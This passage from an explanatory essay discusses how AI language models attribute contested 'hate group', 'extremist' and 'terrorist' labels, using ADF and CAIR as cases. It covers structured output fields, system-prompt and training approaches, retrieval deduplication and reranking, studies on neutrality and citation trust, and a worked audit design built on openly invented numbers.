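Companies also use models to screen organizations. A program might give a model the names of 5,000 charities and have it fill in the field "extremist: yes/no" for each. Such software often lets the model output only "yes" or "no", so it can't add "according to the SPLC", even if it would do so in conversation or has been instructed to attribute the label.

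Mistakes in these fields can do more harm than mistakes in a chat, because an organization can lose services, as Bangert says ADF did. Smaller organizations may have fewer alternatives. Catholic News Agency reports that the Ruth Institute, which says its main concern is family breakdown, lost the ability to raise money online in 2017 after the SPLC listed it.

A model may not choose "unclear" even when it is offered as a third value. In one version of their test of conflicting sources, Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered". Seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 4 percent, though nothing in the test showed which fact was true. The models were fairly small, and newer ones may choose such an option more often.

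A better form asks for facts about the label instead of a verdict on the organization. Filled in for ADF and CAIR, it might look like this:

| Field | ADF | CAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Anti-LGBTQ hate group | Domestic terrorist organization |
| Source | SPLC, a private advocacy group | Florida's governor and Cabinet |
| Date | Listed since 2016, still listed in December 2026 | Designated 29 September 2026, in effect from 5 November |
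| Criteria | Beliefs or practices that malign a class of people | A 2026 state law; officials allege a front for Hamas and the Muslim Brotherhood |
| Dispute | ADF rejects the label | CAIR denies the allegation and asked an appeals court to intervene in November |
| Legal effect | None | Supporting CAIR can be a felony in Florida |

The criteria field should include the dates of the evidence where possible, since PolitiFact found that many of the SPLC's examples for ADF were old.

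CAIR's case shows why the date field matters. Governor Ron DeSantis first labeled CAIR a terrorist organization in an executive order in December 2025. A federal court blocked the order in March 2026, and Florida then passed the law behind the current designation. If a company had recorded only "yes" in January, the entry would have looked the same in April, after the court had blocked the order, and in November, when the designation rested on the new law.

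If the software simply turns these fields back into "block" or "allow", it restores the original problem. Someone at the company should decide whether to do business with an organization, be able to explain the decision, and give the organization a way to correct errors.

### Getting a model to use the chosen form

The easiest way to change a model's answers is to add an instruction to its system prompt, though models don't always follow instructions. The prompt could say, "If you mention that someone has called an organization a hate group, extremist or terrorist, name who did so in the same sentence. State the label as fact only when independent sources agree on it. Apply this rule to organizations of every political leaning." This is more useful than telling a model to be neutral, because it could follow that instruction by writing that "some consider" ADF a hate group, without saying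 who does.

Training can make the habit of attributing labels more durable. A developer could show the model pairs of answers and reward the one that names the source of the label. The examples should cover organizations of different politics, or the model may learn to attribute labels only for one side. They should also include the Klan, with a preference for the answer that states the label plainly, without attribution, so that the model doesn't learn to hedge about everything. The developer can then test the model on organizations that were not in the examples.

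Schuster and colleagues trained a model to be less influenced by repetition. Using 1,500 conflicts about invented people and things, they gave a copy of a small Google model each conflict with and without a repeated passage, and trained the copy to answer as the original model had without the repetition. The training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, also worked for types of source that the model hadn't seen in training. However, the copy kept only about 72.5 percent of the original model's preference for government sources over unattributed information.

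A developer can also remove repetition before the text reaches the model. The system could group pages by shared wording, links and named sources, then pass on the SPLC's original profile with a note of how many other pages repeat its label. It should keep any article that adds its own reporting. Schuster and colleagues warn that removing duplicates is harder in real systems than in their tests, and that a system should take into account who the sources are when doing so.

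Dropping copies of a document probably loses little useful information. Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, gave small models up to five documents about fictional events and asked short factual questions. Extra copies or paraphrases of one document didn't significantly improve the answers. Documents from different genres, such as news, blogs and encyclopedias, improved correctness by 17 to 47 percent. But documents from different genres may rely on the same source, so a system that selects only for variety could still pass on one SPLC judgment several times.

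Retrieval systems can also rank documents partly by the reliability of their sources. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies each document's relevance score by a reliability value for its type of source. A page with a relevance of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.5 would score 0.45, below a page with a relevance of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.9, which would score 0.54. In a test on 120 health documents, this method raised the precision of the top five results from 0.48 to 0.72.

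It is harder to agree on such a value for the SPLC or its critics than for a medical journal. A developer who gave the SPLC 0.9 and the Daily Signal 0.4 would have settled much of the dispute before the model read anything, and users would never see the numbers. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) describes the alternative of putting background on each source next to its passage when the model writes the answer. This seems better for watchdogs because the model can pass a description such as "a private advocacy group" on to the user.

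Finally, before repeating a label, the model should check whether it is still current. It can look for the organization on the watchdog's or government's latest list. If the name is gone, the model should write, for example, that the SPLC listed the group until a certain year, and give any reason the SPLC published for removing it. If the page won't load, the model can give the date of the last list it has. This check matters most for labels that still appear in copies after the original is withdrawn, such as entries from the glossary that the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) withdrew in 2025.

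### Experiments on neutrality and trust

According to Harrison, the neutral answers that people preferred in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's experiment were more likely to contain words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", and people were more willing to use models that gave such answers. A model can use all these words without saying who calls ADF a hate group, so better ratings don't show that it attributes the label better.

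A later study, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tested answers that presented both sides. In it, 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. Some were models' usual answers. In others, GPT-5.4 either argued for one side or wrote a short paragraph for each side and a sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two-sided answers scored 0.68 among people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the liberal side. GPT-5.4's usual answers scored 0.60 and 0.72.

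People slightly preferred answers that argued for their own side. Those scored about 0.75, so the two-sided answers lost less than 10 percent of approval on average. The loss was much larger on some issues, reaching 26 percent among abortion opponents. Two-sided answers about ADF may therefore meet more resistance, since opposing abortion is one of its main causes. People also gave lower ratings when the question was politically charged, so a model may have trouble satisfying both sides when a user asks "Why is ADF a hate group?"

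The fuller answer, which gives the SPLC's reasons and ADF's reply, resembles these two-sided answers. However, Stray and colleagues deliberately chose disputes about values, and whether ADF maligned gay people in 2003 is partly a question of fact, which people's approval of an answer can't settle. Some participants complained of false "both-sides-ism", including one who wrote that school vouchers don't have two sides. That complaint would be justified if a model gave the Klan's side its own paragraph.

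Research suggests that a link is a poor substitute for naming the source. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and received answers with zero, one or five citations. They trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Even citations picked at random from other people's questions raised trust, though less than relevant ones did.

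Participants checked the citations in just under 10 percent of the answers that had any (193 of 1,976). If people treat chatbots' links to the SPLC the same way, most people who read "ADF is a hate group" followed by a link would trust the sentence more without learning whose judgment it was. The data are from March 2024, and people may have become more careful since. None of these experiments compared a label stated as fact with the same label attributed to the SPLC, so the effect of attribution on trust is still unmeasured.

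### An audit with invented numbers

An audit can measure whether a model treats labeled organizations alike. Suppose researchers choose 40 organizations that someone has labeled hateful, extremist or terrorist, 20 of them conservative and 20 progressive. They ask the model about each one in four wordings: "What is X?", "Tell me about X", "Is X extremist?" and "Why is X extremist?" They ask each question ten times in separate conversations, because a model's answers vary. That makes 20 × 4 × 10 = 800 answers for each side.

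Coders then record whether each answer uses the label in the model's own voice, attributes it to a named source, attributes it vaguely ("has been called"), ties it to a definition, rejects it or omits it. They also note whether the answer includes the criteria for the label and the organization's reply. The researchers should decide in advance which result matters most, because with enough categories, one is likely to differ by chance.

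Suppose the model states the label in its own voice in 24 percent of answers about conservative organizations and 10 percent of answers about progressive ones, a gap of 14 points. If all 1,600 answers were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.24 × 0.76/800 + 0.10 × 0.90/800), or about 1.85 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of about 3.6 points, so the true gap would probably be between 10 and 18 points, and the researchers would report a clear double standard.

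But the answers aren't independent. If a model calls ADF a hate group once, it will probably do so again, so 40 answers about ADF provide much less information than one answer about each of 40 organizations. In the extreme case, a model would either always or never state the label in its own voice for a given organization. Then 24 percent would mean about five of the 20 conservative organizations and 10 percent would mean two progressive ones, so the whole finding would depend on a difference of about three organizations.

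The researchers should therefore calculate one own-voice rate for each organization and compare those rates. Suppose the rates on each side have a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of each side's average is then 25/√20, or 5.6 points, and the standard error of the gap is √2 times as large, or 7.9. That gives a margin of about 15.5 points, which is wider than the 14-point gap. The true gap could be anywhere from about −1.5 to 29.5 points, so the audit hasn't shown whether the model applies a double standard.

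Asking each question 100 times instead of ten would cut the first, mistaken margin to about 1.1 points but barely change the second. The audit needs more organizations, about 50 on each side if the spread stays the same, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 14 points.

An audit should also use one language or treat language as a separate variable. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested models' political neutrality in 16 languages and found that the language of the prompt accounted for about five times as much of the variation as the choice of model. The effect varied by topic, and the test couldn't fully separate the language from the wording of the translations. Researchers should also run all the questions within a few days, record whether the model searched the web, and report the results for each wording separately.

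### Matching the organizations

Even a precisely measured gap wouldn't prove slant if the conservative organizations had behaved worse, so the researchers need pairs of organizations with similar conduct. They could match the pairs on violence by members acting for the group, false or degrading statements about a class of people, how old those statements are, and whether the group works mainly through courts, protests or threats. Size and press coverage matter too, since models know more about famous organizations.

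The labels must also be comparable. ADF and CAIR are useful for trying out the forms of answer, but they would make a poor pair in this audit because ADF's label comes from a private group and CAIR's is a state designation. "Terrorist" is also a more serious accusation than "hate group". Good matches on the progressive side may be hard to find because InfluenceWatch has no list of hate groups.

People with differing politics should judge the matches. The researchers could write a short file on each organization's conduct, remove its name and the names of its causes where possible, and give the files to three conservative and three progressive coders, who would rate the conduct separately. A pair would stay in the audit only if most coders on each side considered the two organizations comparable. Some coders will still recognize ADF from its court cases, so the researchers should ask them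 whether they did and check whether it changed their ratings.

Good matching also makes the audit more precise, because the researchers can compare the two organizations within each pair. If the differences within 20 pairs had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin would fall from 15.5 points to about 8.8, which is small enough to establish a 14-point gap.

Coders of differing politics should also read a sample of the model's answers, with the organizations' names hidden. It is easier to judge whether a sentence names the source of a label than whether an essay is even-handed, which Anthropic's human graders sometimes disagreed about. The coders will still disagree about phrases such as "a listed hate group", so they need a written rule for them before they start.

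The audit should include, as a separate check, a few organizations whose labels hardly anyone disputes, such as a Klan chapter and a left-wing group with convictions for bombings. For these, the model should state the label plainly instead of attributing it to a watchdog group. A model that attributed every label would fail this check, even though it would look perfectly fair in the main comparison.
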